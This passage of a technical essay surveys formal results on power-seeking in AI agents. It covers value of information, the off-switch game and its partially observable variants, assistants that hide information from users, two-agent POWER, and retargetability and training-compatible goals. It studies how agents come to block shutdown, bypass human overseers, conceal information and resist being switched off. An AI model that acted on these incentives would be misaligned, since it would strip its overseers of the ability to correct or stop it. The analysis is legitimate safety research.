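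The proof starts from the shape of the value function. The value of a fixed plan, which specifies what the agent will do after each observation, is the average of its values in the hidden states, weighted by the belief. Plotted against the belief, it is therefore a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions. In the tiger problem with one step left, let p be the probability that the tiger is behind the left door. Opening the left door is worth 10 − 110p, opening the right door is worth 110p − 100, and listening is worth −1. The optimal value at each belief is the highest of these three lines. It falls from 10 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 0.1, stays there until p = 0.9, and then rises to 10 again. The value function is convex because a maximum of straight lines always bends upwards like this.

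A free observation replaces the belief b with one of several new beliefs, b_o, whose average is b, as the microphone readings showed. For a convex function, the average of the values at these points is at least the value at their average:

$$\sum_o P(o)\,V_R^*(b_o)\;\ge\;V_R^*(b).$$

The agent can always ignore what it has observed and carry on with its old plan, so a free observation never lowers its expected optimal value. This holds for every reward function R, so it also holds after averaging over reward functions. POWER subtracts the reward for the present belief, but that reward is the same on average before and after the observation. A free observation therefore never lowers expected POWER, whatever the reward distribution.

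For the coffee robot at γ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, a free reading raises the expected value from 18.05 to 18.24. The robot always blocks the off switch without the reading, but with it the robot fetches the coffee instead whenever it hears silence, which is half the time. More information increases what this robot can achieve and makes it disable the off switch less often, so a gain in POWER from information need not mean more interference with human control.

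Information can also be worthless. If the first reading is footsteps, the robot's belief is 0.85, and a second reading takes it to 0.97 or 0.5. The robot blocks in either case, so the second reading doesn't change what it does.

#### Blackwell's theorem

Most comparisons of POWER average over reward functions, and most comparisons of options count how many reward functions favor each one. Some comparisons between sources of information hold in every decision problem. David Blackwell proved in 1953 that two ways of ranking signals are equivalent. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, state the result for information channels, which give the probability of each signal in each state. One channel is at least as useful as a second in every decision problem if and only if passing the first channel's output through a further channel can reproduce the second.

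If adding noise to one channel's output can reproduce another channel, the first is at least as good for every goal. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives the reason, which is that an agent with the better channel can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with the worse one. For example, the robot can reverse each reading from its 85 percent microphone with probability 3/14, which makes the result right 0.85 − 0.7 × 3/14 = 70 percent of the time. It can therefore do anything that it could have done with a 70 percent microphone, so no goal about the world gives it a reason to prefer the worse one. The converse, that a channel at least as good for every goal can always reproduce the other with added noise, is much harder to prove. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) states Blackwell's classical result for finite sets of states and signals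 and a single decision-maker.

The same imitation works over many steps, as long as the sensor affects only what the agent learns, because the agent can add noise to each reading as it arrives. *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making* (2012) proves a related result for a problem with measurement costs, that an ordering of observation models implies a corresponding ordering of the optimal costs.

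*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that Blackwell's ranking of signals is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a room has three exits, to x, y and w. One sign marks the exit to x, and another marks the exit to y. An agent that cares only about reaching x prefers the first sign, while one that cares only about reaching y prefers the second. With independent uniform rewards, the two signs give the same POWER, but neither provides enough information to reproduce the other.

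The unanimity also depends on rewards being assigned to states of the world. A person who wants a film's ending to surprise them has a reason to avoid free information, but the belief MDP can't represent this preference unless the modeller adds the person's knowledge to the state. If another party has its own information or reacts to what the agent knows, we can no longer use a theorem about a single decision-maker to determine whether more information helps.

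#### Information at a price

Not all goals favour information if the agent must give up reward to get it. In the two-exit room, the signal raises the agent's value by (q − 1/2)(M − m), so it helps most when the agent cares a lot about the difference between x and y. Suppose the signal has an accuracy of 0.85 and getting it reduces the agent's reward by 0.05. The agent then benefits overall if M − m is above 0.05/0.35, or 1/7. Two independent uniform rewards differ by more than 1/7 with probability (6/7)², so about 73 percent of goals favour getting the signal.

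The coffee robot should never spend a step listening, because blocking at once already has a value of γ × γ/(1−γ), and listening would have the same value even if it made the robot certain that the human had left. The robot can use that step to remove the danger instead of checking whether it is there. An agent that seeks power in one way, such as blocking, may therefore have no use for another, such as gathering information.

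A detour to gather information is sometimes clearly worthwhile. In an example from MIT's slides, a robot approaches a T junction with a reward of +100 on one side and −100 on the other. It doesn't know which side is which, but a map elsewhere in the maze shows this. If both arrangements are equally likely, choosing a side without the map has an expected reward of zero. With the map, the robot can collect the +100, so it should first move away from the reward to consult the map.

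The slides also describe a common shortcut called QMDP, in which the planner assumes that it will see the full state from the next step on. A robot that plans this way has no reason to fetch the map, since it expects to know the answer anyway. So even if information helps with most goals, a given system will look for it only if it plans for what it doesn't know.

Gathering information may itself give an agent a reason to stay switched on. In his dissertation, Turner gives the example of Atari games, where avoiding death helps an agent both finish the game and satisfy a curiosity-based objective.

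### Reversible dynamics

In the pixel environment, the tendency to favour survival disappeared when goals could depend on the agent's actions. It can also disappear when goals depend only on states, if the dynamics are deterministic and reversible, because the final state then contains a record of everything the agent did.

Turner added in the post introducing the pixel environment that reversibility alone isn't enough to remove the tendency if the agent doesn't observe the full state. A two-action version of the environment shows why. Suppose the agent's second action always leaves a slightly different pattern of heat in the machine, even if the agent is "dead" because it first flipped pixel 1. Four states of the world are then possible whether the agent starts with pixel 1 or pixel 2. If a goal can score all of these states separately, the two first actions tie.

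If the agent sees only the screen, all four second picks after death give the same sequence of images, while starting with pixel 2 still leads to four different sequences. If a goal assigns a separate value to each sequence of images, with no ties, dying is best for only one variant in five. The heat still differs depending on what the agent did, but the goal can't take it into account.

This works because the goals in Turner's post score what the agent observes. If the goal scores the hidden state itself, covering the heat sensor changes nothing. An agent that knows the starting state and the rules can work out which pattern its picks will produce, so it still has four outcomes to choose from if it dies, and the tie remains. Limited observability therefore restricts what the agent knows and, for goals about observations, what it can care about.

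Designers of real systems often have to compute rewards from sensor data, so goals about observations are common. The theory of such goals is incomplete outside power-seeking too. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a theorem that one can recover an approximate model of the world from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent. The original theorem required the agent to see the full state and act deterministically. The paper removes each of these requirements, but leaves open what one could recover from an agent that is capable only at goals about its observations.

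### What is still missing for infinite POMDPs

These theorems can still apply to a POMDP with infinitely many beliefs. If there are finitely many hidden states, actions and observations, and the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, it has finitely many plans. The tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, has three plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five. Each plan gives one lottery, and theorem A.13 can be used to compare finite sets of lotteries.

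With an unlimited horizon, the number of plans is infinite. Discounting helps because it makes distant rewards matter very little. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, everything after the first 200 steps is worth less than 0.001 in total, so ignoring it can't reverse a preference larger than that. But the count for "most" goals also includes variants with smaller preferences, which need a separate argument. Turner also pointed out that it isn't clear how to define the undominated options in an infinite set, and some of the key results fail without that definition. He suggested that finite sets might be enough, since a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes and plan only finitely far ahead. That is a reasonable defence of the theorems as descriptions of how an agent plans, but the modeller still has to choose the cutoff.

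POMDPs with infinitely many hidden states are harder still. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that their general counting theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but that they did not see how to apply it to infinite-state POMDPs. One problem is the counting itself. Suppose one action leaves open the outcomes numbered 1, 3, 5 and so on, and another leaves open 2, 4, 6 and so on. Each set contains a thousand separate copies of the other, because an infinite list can be split into a thousand infinite lists. The usual argument would then give each action a thousand-to-one majority over the other, which is possible only because multiplying an infinite number by a thousand doesn't make it larger. To get a useful answer, researchers would have to replace the count with a probability distribution over goals and justify that choice.

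Later work doesn't seem to have filled this gap. Tarsney's list of power-seeking theorems in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* ends in 2023, and his own results cover finite decision trees with finitely many outcomes. A POMDP with finitely many states and a fixed horizon fits into such a tree, with a chance node for each observation, but an infinite POMDP does not. Thorstad's June 2026 critique still uses the 2021 model, which has a finite set of visible states, as its main example.

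## Adding a human overseer who sees different things

The coffee robot's original model includes no human, only a 0.1 chance that fetching ends in Off. That chance could stand for a loose power cable, or for a person who has noticed that the robot is about to spill hot coffee on a child. Blocking raises the robot's POWER by the same amount either way, but it overrides someone only in the second case. A single-agent model treats the two cases identically because it doesn't include other people's goals, which the robot could help or harm. Jacob Stavrianos, who worked on this problem with Turner as his mentor, wrote that the single-agent results left it unclear how to formalise the intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents will fight over resources.

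To judge whether a human loses when the robot gains, the modeller has to give the human a payoff and a choice. If the human and the robot see different things, the human also needs her own observations.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that is considering an action worth U to the human. The robot wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know U. It moves first and has three choices:

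- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can tell the human its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if U = +10 | Payoff if U = −10 | Expected payoff |
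|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action exactly when it is bad. If π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

which is 6 − 2 = 4 here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational and knows U, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. They compare this to the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker, since the human's choice tells the robot the sign of U.

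The result depends on the link between her choice and U. Suppose she presses the switch 40 percent of the time, as before, but at random. Waiting is then worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot should act at once. The coffee robot's transition table can represent only a human who presses at random like this. Uncertainty about the goal doesn't help there either, because an agent in an MDP that can't learn anything more about its reward function behaves exactly as it would if it were certain of the average one.

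The proof also assumes that the robot and the human share a goal, that the human chooses without error, and that waiting does not reduce the payoff. In the example, the robot would do better to act if waiting reduced the payoff by more than 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the assumption about errors by letting the human make mistakes, more often when less is at stake:

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

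A higher β means a less reliable human. With payoffs of +10 and −10, she makes the wrong choice equally often whether the action is good or bad. If e is that error rate and p is the robot's probability that the action is good, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting therefore beats acting only when e is below 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong to act. At p = 0.6 her error rate has to be below 40 percent, and at p = 0.99 it has to be below 1 percent.

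This makes the incentive fragile in a robot that learns. As its confidence grows, the benefit of waiting shrinks towards zero, even with a perfect human, and smaller and smaller human errors make bypassing her optimal. A robot that is certain of U should wait only if she never errs. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken about U would bypass the human for the same reason.

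Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered the distributions in the original off-switch paper unrealistic. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, they extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In both papers, the human may choose badly. The problem is different when she chooses well but lacks some of the facts.

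### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the human and the AI separate observations. The game has four steps:

1. Chance draws a state from a known prior. The human and the AI each receive an observation, and the state determines the joint probabilities of the two observations.
2. The AI acts, switches itself off or waits, knowing only its own observation.
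3. If the AI waits, the human lets it act or switches it off, knowing only her own observation and that it waited.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

The state can include the human's preferences, so the original game is a special case. Both players know the rules, and the solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

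In their main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has received code that works on one of the two versions, legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

| Human sees | AI sees legacy code | AI sees modern code |
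|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, although it shares her goal and knows that half of those runs will fail.

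This example shows that partial observability can give an AI a reason to disable its off switch. The paper's introduction cites proposition 4.3 for this result, but that proposition covers simpler cases, in which one player's observations are redundant, that is, they depend on the state only through what the other player sees. If the AI's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits, and if the human's are redundant, there is one in which the AI never waits. Both results hold even if neither player knows the whole state.

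### Waiting as a signal

An AI that knows everything the human knows never has to wait for her approval, but it can still wait when it judges the action good and switch itself off otherwise. If she knows this rule, she can infer from its waiting that the action is good, so she always agrees. The payoff is the same as if the AI had acted alone. Garber and colleagues don't include this policy in proposition 4.3, but it follows from their observation that waiting can give the human one bit of information.

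So the AI gains strictly from bypassing her only when both have private information. In the file example, the AI waits both to defer to the human and to signal that the code is modern. She can then safely agree on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0. If the AI also waited with legacy code, she could no longer tell the two types apart. Letting the AI send one extra bit solves this problem completely in this case. It reports the type of code and always waits, she runs only compatible code, and the payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

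The AI can signal what it knows by waiting only if the human draws an inference from the wait. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores the fact that the AI chose to wait. Suppose only the AI knows whether an action is worth +10, with probability 0.4, or −10. The action is worth −2 on average, so this human switches the AI off whenever it asks. The AI's best response is to act without asking whenever the action is good, for an expected payoff of 4. With this kind of human, private information on the AI's side alone is enough to give the AI a reason to bypass the off switch.

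The inference also relies on the shared goal. If the AI might have a different goal, its waiting is weaker evidence that the action is good.

### Remedies that can backfire

Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or the AI less, does not always make the AI wait for the human more often. It may seem surprising, because an AI with no information to add to the human's can always wait.

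**Informing the human.** The files example now has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

| Human's version | AI sees code A | AI sees code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she refuses on 1.x, where running the code is worth −0.75 on average, and agrees on 2.0. The AI always waits, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, it is best for her to agree on 1.1 and 2.0, which avoids the −5. But that rule is wrong for code A on both 1.0 and 1.1, so the AI runs code A without asking and waits only with code B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, and the AI defers half as often.

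**Keeping the AI ignorant.** An AI can fix all the bugs in a programmer's code at the risk of adding new ones. For a novice, this is worth 2, 3 or 4 when there are few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. All six cases are equally likely, and only the programmer knows her own skill. An AI that can tell few, some and many bugs apart waits unless there are many. An AI that can't tell some from many acts without waiting in both cases, because the average is still favourable. It waits a third of the time instead of two thirds, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

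Changing how much the human and the AI can say to each other can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the AI has three possible observations and always waits if it can't send messages. They claim that when it can send one of two messages, it waits only after two of the observations, which together can be arbitrarily rare. With three messages, it can report exactly what it observed and always wait again. In the example as printed, the AI with two messages does equally well if it always waits and sends the same message after the first and third observations. Raising one payoff by half breaks this tie in favour of the paper's claim. Another example shows that letting the human say less can also make the AI wait less.

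When the human and the agent both play optimally, more information or more messages never lower the expected payoff. New information lets them take the action in a better set of states. This may require the agent to defer to the human more often or less often, because deference is only a means to a higher payoff.

This weakens the link between disabling the switch and harming the human. In these games, the AI and the human share the same payoff, so whenever the AI gains by bypassing her, she gains too. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may not express all of her preferences. If she also cares about staying in control, for example, a payoff of 7/4 may not be better for her than 1. They don't claim that their examples are common in practice, and the game lasts only one round.

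### Hiding things from the human

Giving a human more information can do harm if the human doesn't reason about the AI. Garber and colleagues give an example in which showing more detail to a human who ignores the AI's choice lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3. In that case, an assistant that could choose what the human sees would prefer to show less detail.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study this incentive more generally in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same reward but would give the human a more informative signal by Blackwell's ranking.

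Even a perfectly aligned assistant may have to interfere. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package. Of the ten versions, some are unavailable and some are incompatible with her other software. Only the assistant knows which are compatible, and it can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible ones. The user can then pick any version she sees, without needing to know that the assistant has edited the list.

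A user who knows the assistant's rule for removing entries learns more from the short list than from the full one, because she can infer which versions are compatible. Yet each removal, taken alone, destroys information, so Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids this kind of interference. They also prove that interfering actions are unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can freely tell the human what it knows. They doubt that communication would remove the need for such actions in practice, since messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

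They find two other incentives, which come from how the human chooses:

- **Testing her preferences.** A user picks between two computers optimised for ordinary processors (CPUs). The assistant makes one of them look as if it were optimised for graphics processors (GPUs), to learn which kind she prefers before it has to choose for her later. If she simply picks the option that looks better, this can be its best response. The incentive disappears if she can tell it her preference and it can tell her what it knows.
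- **Making her decision easier.** A user has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. If her errors follow a formula like the one above with β = 1, the summary is worth about 3.93 on average and the manual about 3.86. The manual produces close decisions half the time, and she makes more mistakes in those.

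In a simulation of the trade-off, the human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two attributes drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. She sees one attribute of each product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide products from her. Each setting was run for 30,000 trials. When the assistant had no private observations, hiding products only reduced the payoff. Hiding became more beneficial as the assistant observed more, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the five products, effectively choosing for her.

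If she always picks the product that looks best to her, she gets 5/6 + 1/2 ≈ 1.33 on average when all five are on view. If the assistant sees its attribute for all five and hides the two or three that score worst on it, her average rises to about 1.42. If it hides four, her average falls back to 1.33, because only one product is left and her own information can't affect the choice.

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. That reason is weaker for the disguised computer, whose user takes the display at face value. Someone who catches an assistant hiding information can't infer from that alone that its goal differs from the human's.

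### POWER for two agents

These games assume a shared goal. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, instead gave a human agent and an AI agent unrelated goals and compared their POWER. Extending the definition to two agents is awkward, because the best value that each can attain depends on what the other does, and a game may have several equilibria. They got around this by optimising the agents in turn:

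1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Find the human agent's optimal policy while the AI agent moves at random.
3. Freeze that policy and find the AI agent's optimal policy against it.
4. Work out what each agent obtains from every state when both policies run together, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

The human agent's POWER is then

$$\mathrm{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_H}_{R_H}(s,\gamma\mid\pi_A)-R_H(s)\right].$$

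Unlike in the single-agent formula, the value here comes from a policy that is no longer optimal, because the human agent learned it before the AI agent had learned anything. Learning in this order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem not to learn at all.

The main experiment used a maze with 31 cells. Each of the two agents could be in any cell, which gives 961 joint states. Harris and Suo calculated the correlation between the agents' POWER across states, with and without a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell.

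| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their reward functions are statistically unrelated. In an earlier experiment on a 3 by 3 grid, the correlation was about −0.5 for unrelated goals and exactly 1 for identical goals. For mixtures of the two cases, it reached zero when the correlation between the rewards was about 0.2.

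The rule against sharing a cell had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when they were adjacent and both lost POWER, so they shared an interest in staying apart. When the agents were far-sighted (γ = 0.99), the AI agent's POWER was highest where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and the human agent's POWER was much lower there. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

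The negative correlations without the rule are surprising, because the agents can pass through each other and neither can restrict the other's movements. They arise because each reward function scores every joint state separately, so the human agent's reward depends as much on the AI agent's position as on its own. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, then without the rule neither could affect the other's reward, and the correlation would be zero. With the rule, being trapped would still harm the human agent, but the AI agent would benefit only if trapping the human agent kept it out of the AI agent's way.

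The frozen policy also makes the human agent easier to exploit, since it never learns to avoid the dead end. And the correlation compares states but doesn't measure how often an optimal AI agent would seek out the ones that are bad for the human agent. The experiments do show that unrelated goals can be enough for a conflict of interest, provided each agent cares about something the other can change. But both agents see the whole maze, so the experiments can't show how private information would affect that conflict.

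Measuring the human's power separately also lets designers use it as an AI's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes an AI that softly maximises an aggregate of people's long-term power over a wide range of goals they might have. The aggregate gives extra weight to avoiding inequality and risk, and allows for social norms and the limits of human rationality. Under such an objective, trapping a person in a corridor would normally lower the AI's own score. The paper concludes only that the objective might be beneficial.

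## Moving from optimal agents to trained ones

The results so far are mostly about agents that follow the best policy for their reward function. A trained agent follows whatever policy its training produced, which can differ from the best one on whether to seek power. At γ = 0.95, the coffee robot's best policy is to block the off switch before fetching. Suppose its designers use value iteration, a standard method that starts every state's value at zero and repeatedly updates it from the values of the states that can follow. After k sweeps, the robot values Delivered at (1 − 0.95ᵏ)/0.05, and it prefers blocking only once that number exceeds 10. This takes 14 sweeps, so if the designers stop after 13, the robot leaves the switch alone.

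Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches optimal behaviour will show the tendencies of optimal agents after some finite time. But many learners never approach optimal behaviour. If a robot learns by trial and error, fetches on its first attempt and never tries Block, further training won't teach it that blocking leads to more reward. The agent may also learn to pursue something other than its training reward. A result about trained agents therefore has to account for poor exploration and unintended goals.

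### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli deal with the first problem by dropping the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter θ and gives the probability f(A | θ) of ending in a set of outcomes A, and the probability f(B | θ) of ending in another set B. The parameter can be a reward function but need not be. In the small Pac-Man example, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. The table counts the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

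| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Tie | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick each ending with probability proportional to e to the power of its value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick any ending at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

An agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives as often as one that tries to do well, because in both cases two of the three endings require survival. An agent following the random rule is still competent, since it picks an ending at random and then steers towards it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that chose left or right at random would die half the time.

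All the rules except the last are retargetable from death to survival. In general, a rule is retargetable from A to B with n permutations if every orbit has permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for each θ in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each permutation reverses the preference, so that f(A | φᵢθ) < f(B | φᵢθ).
2. Each permuted parameter φᵢθ belongs to Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
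3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit that favour A.

Theorem 3.6 states that B then wins by at least n to one in every orbit:

$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|\ \ge\ n\,\left|\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}\right|.$$

Here θ′ ranges over the members of the orbit that belong to Θ. The proof is the earlier counting argument for n copies. Condition 1 gives n parameters that favour B for each member that favours A, condition 2 ensures that these parameters are all in Θ, and condition 3 prevents double counting.

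Unlike the earlier version, this one doesn't refer to rewards, optimal policies or MDPs, so applying it can go wrong only if one of the conditions fails. Suppose a goal can assign only one value to death and one to fruit of either kind. Swapping death with the cherry then has the same effect as swapping it with the apple, so condition 3 allows only one permutation and the two-to-one majority is no longer guaranteed. Condition 2 depends on which parameters the analyst considers possible. If Θ contains only the reward functions that a sensible designer might write, a swap can easily produce one outside Θ. Thorstad's complaint that permuted goals are "motivationally inert" can be read as a reason to doubt condition 2.

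Turner and Tadepalli call the rule in the last row of the table "stubborn". It chooses death whatever the parameter is, so it fails condition 1 and shows no tendency to survive. A rule that always chose survival would be just as inflexible, but it would count as retargetable from death to survival because it never chooses death. So being retargetable in this sense doesn't mean an agent is easy to steer.

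### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is notoriously hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. They focus on whether a trained agent leaves the first room, because most of what it could do in the game lies beyond that room.

The analysis starts with the first move, a choice among five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. A simple learner tries the actions over 100 trials, estimates the reward for each and then picks the one with the highest estimate. If it treats all five actions alike, swapping the rewards for "down" and another action also swaps its chances of picking them. Reward functions that make it more likely to pick one of the other four actions therefore outnumber those that make it more likely to pick "down"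 by at least four to one.

Suppose that "down" is the only action that doesn't kill the player. This learner would usually die, because it compares only the immediate rewards for actions. An agent that compared final outcomes would usually go down, because that keeps more outcomes available. So we need to know whether training can retarget an agent over actions or over outcomes before concluding that the agent will tend to survive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning, but also less useful in practice.

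For the game as a whole, the reward depends on the screen after 1,000 steps. If an agent can reach any available screen and picks the one with the highest reward, the counting argument applies directly. Far more screens require leaving the room than don't, so most reward functions favour leaving. But a reward function that assigns an unrelated number to every screen would look like random noise to a person, and an algorithm would struggle to learn from it.

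They therefore turn to a simpler kind of reward, with one weight for each type of item the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. A player who leaves can also finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet. There are 24 ways to assign four different positive weights to the items, and the key gets the largest weight in six of them. An agent that could finish with only one item would leave the room under the other 18. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same three-to-one majority for an agent that maximises this kind of reward.

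#### An algorithm that cannot leave the room

DQN, or deep Q-network, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that became well known for playing Atari games. In published experiments, its standard version scored zero in one of these games, Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key, which the player needs to leave the first room.

The four weights therefore have no effect on DQN's training. DQN never finds a sword, however many points one is worth, so it receives zero reward at every step under all 24 assignments and learns the same behaviour each time. In this game, DQN is stubborn in the table's sense only because it explores too poorly for the reward function to influence it.

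#### An algorithm that explores well

Now suppose an algorithm can explore the three rooms to the right of the first one, which contain a sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword. Swapping the two weights would then make the agent leave to get the sword, so the algorithm is retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli's list of possible inventories allows a shorter argument. The agent can also finish with both a sword and a key, which is better than a key alone for any positive weights, so a competent learner would always leave. The swap is needed only if the agent has to choose between the items. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be retargetable over even more of the level.

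Turner and Tadepalli call their analysis semi-formal, and it includes no training experiments. They base the claim about DQN on published scores and the claims about better algorithms on reasoning about what an agent that explores well would learn. Turner and Tadepalli also have to exclude the reward function that gives all four items a weight of zero, because permuting the weights leaves it unchanged and an agent without any reward tends to stay in the first room.

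#### Are better algorithms more retargetable?

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because a good method can train an agent for many different tasks. In 2022, they wrote that training an agent to complete a task wasn't yet dangerous, because the agents of the time couldn't learn the complex actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes, even though an optimal agent would have a reason to do so. If that is right, a weak agent's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger agent trained the same way would behave.

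But a training method can be highly retargetable over an agent's tasks without being retargetable over its response to shutdown. For example, a method might produce a robot that fetches coffee, tea or the post, depending on the reward, but always accepts being switched off. Better exploration would fix DQN's lack of retargetability, but it wouldn't necessarily change how this robot responds to shutdown, because that response comes from the method's design.

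Some researchers are trying to build agents that accept shutdown in this way. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a capable agent with a settled goal has a reason to weaken humans' ability to override it. He excludes agents with incomplete preferences, which neither prefer one option to the other nor treat the two as equally good for some pairs of options. He notes that a shutdown proposal by Thornley deliberately gives agents such preferences.

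### Goals that fit the training data

An agent that explores well may still learn a goal that differs from its training reward, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, do not assume that the two are the same. They assume only that training gives the agent some goal, that a reward function can represent this goal, and that the goal is consistent with what the agent did in training.

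They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the trained agent's action is the best one in every state visited during training. Their example is CoinRun, a game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training data. When the coin was elsewhere, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

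#### The swap and theorem 2

Suppose a coffee robot has trained only in a laboratory and now finds itself in an unfamiliar office. It can accept shutdown, or it can go to the kitchen, the hall or the charging dock and stay there. These rooms are recurrent states, meaning that the robot can return to them again and again. Krakovna and Kramar's argument works as follows:

1. Take a training-compatible goal for which shutdown is the best choice in the office.
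2. Swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for one of the rooms.
3. The robot visited neither state in training, so the rewards on the training data stay the same and the new goal is still training-compatible.
4. If the robot is farsighted enough, the new goal favours going to that room over shutting down.

With three rooms, there are three such swaps. Theorem 2 shows that they meet the conditions of theorem 3.6, with Θ as the training-compatible goal set. So, ignoring ties, at least three quarters of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown. With n suitable recurrent states, the share is at least n/(n+1).

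Step 4 relies on proposition 3, which compares how often the agent can collect each reward. The shutdown state pays only once. A recurrent state pays on every visit, and its expected discounted visit count is

$$V_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s_{\text{rec}})\right].$$

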